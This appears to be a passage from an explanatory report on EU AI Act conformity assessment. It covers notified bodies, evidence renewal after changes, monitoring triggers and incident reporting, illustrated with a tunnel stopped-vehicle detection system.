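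The total number of bodies would overstate the capacity for any one product, because each body may assess only what its codes cover. The European Union's 2026 regulation has separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and for technologies such as text processing and image and video processing. The provider of a face recognition system therefore has to find a body that is designated for its product and has time to assess it.

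The law requires notified bodies to be competent and independent. Recital 126 of the Act, as reproduced by DATUREX, adds that they should have suitable cybersecurity and no conflicts of interest. They usually demonstrate competence through accreditation, in which a national body checks them against a standard. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the product certification standard, EN ISO/IEC 17065, for assessments under Annex VII, and regard a body accredited only for auditing management systems as unqualified to assess technical systems.

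These accreditation standards cover many kinds of product, so accreditation doesn't by itself show that an assessor can recognise leaked test data or a badly adapted attack. The draft European standard prEN 18285 should help somewhat. VDE describes it as a framework that sets out assessment phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence required for each part of the Act. A more direct check would be to give assessors sample files with planted faults and count how many they find.

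Independence is harder to secure, because the provider usually chooses the notified body and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised this arrangement. Annex VII requires the provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which is a modest safeguard against shopping around for a lenient one. A body that depends on repeat customers still has more reason to resist pressure than the tunnel company's own employee, because it could lose its designation by giving in.

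The provider pays for the retest, although Article 62 requires lower fees for smaller companies. The retest also takes time. At 200 stops per tunnel a year, collecting 1,000 new natural events would take five tunnels a full year. Companies will be tempted to skimp on the retest, so it makes sense to set aside untouched footage from the start and have someone other than the developers keep it.

### When the evidence needs renewing

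A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but evidence can go out of date even when the system has not been substantially modified. The table applies the Act's definition of a substantial modification to five events in the life of the tunnel system.

| Event | New conformity assessment? | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned retraining | Yes, if it affects compliance | All performance tests, with newly adapted attacks |
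| Retraining within limits documented at the first assessment | No | The tests that the documented plan requires |
| Unplanned move to a cheaper chip | Yes, if it affects compliance | The main tests and any certificates, on the new chip |
| Sale for tunnels with two-way traffic | Yes, because the intended purpose changes | The risk analysis, and tests in two-way tunnels |
| Much more smoke than expected, with unchanged software | No | Tests in smoke, and the overall miss rate |

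Where the legal question depends on compliance, the tunnel company can't settle it without test results, so it should renew the evidence first. Annex VII has a lower threshold for involving the notified body. The provider must inform the body of any planned change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose, and the body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the company makes that decision itself.

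Monitoring also needs a trigger that the company sets in advance. Suppose operators use breakdown records to find stopped vehicles that the system missed. At a true miss rate of 2%, the system would miss 8 or more of 200 stops in the declared conditions slightly less than 5% of the time. One tunnel with 8 misses in a year should therefore prompt an investigation. Among 100 tunnels at that rate, about five would reach 8 misses by chance, so reaching the trigger does not by itself prove that the claim is false. The European Union's 2026 regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

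The company has less time after a serious incident. If a missed vehicle leads to a death, Article 73 requires the company to report to the authority within ten days of becoming aware of the incident. Until it has informed the authority, the company must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asks when an updated system is still the same system. In one example, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system every night for about a month during an outbreak, while hospital engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the system's explanations become useless to clinicians. Ferrario would treat two versions as the same only if they have the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same level of performance against those requirements.

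The first two conditions help determine whether old evidence still applies. The third needs a tolerance, because two samples from an unchanged detector rarely give exactly the same miss rate. Ferrario also combines the requirements into a single level, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of robustness. For the tunnel detector, comparing the clean-lens and wet-lens results separately is safer.

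When two copies run at the same time, evidence from one tunnel applies to the other if the software, settings and cameras match and both tunnels lie within the tested domain. If an operator changes the alarm threshold in its own control room, the company's results no longer apply to that copy. An operator that substantially modifies the system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes over the duty to produce the evidence. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.
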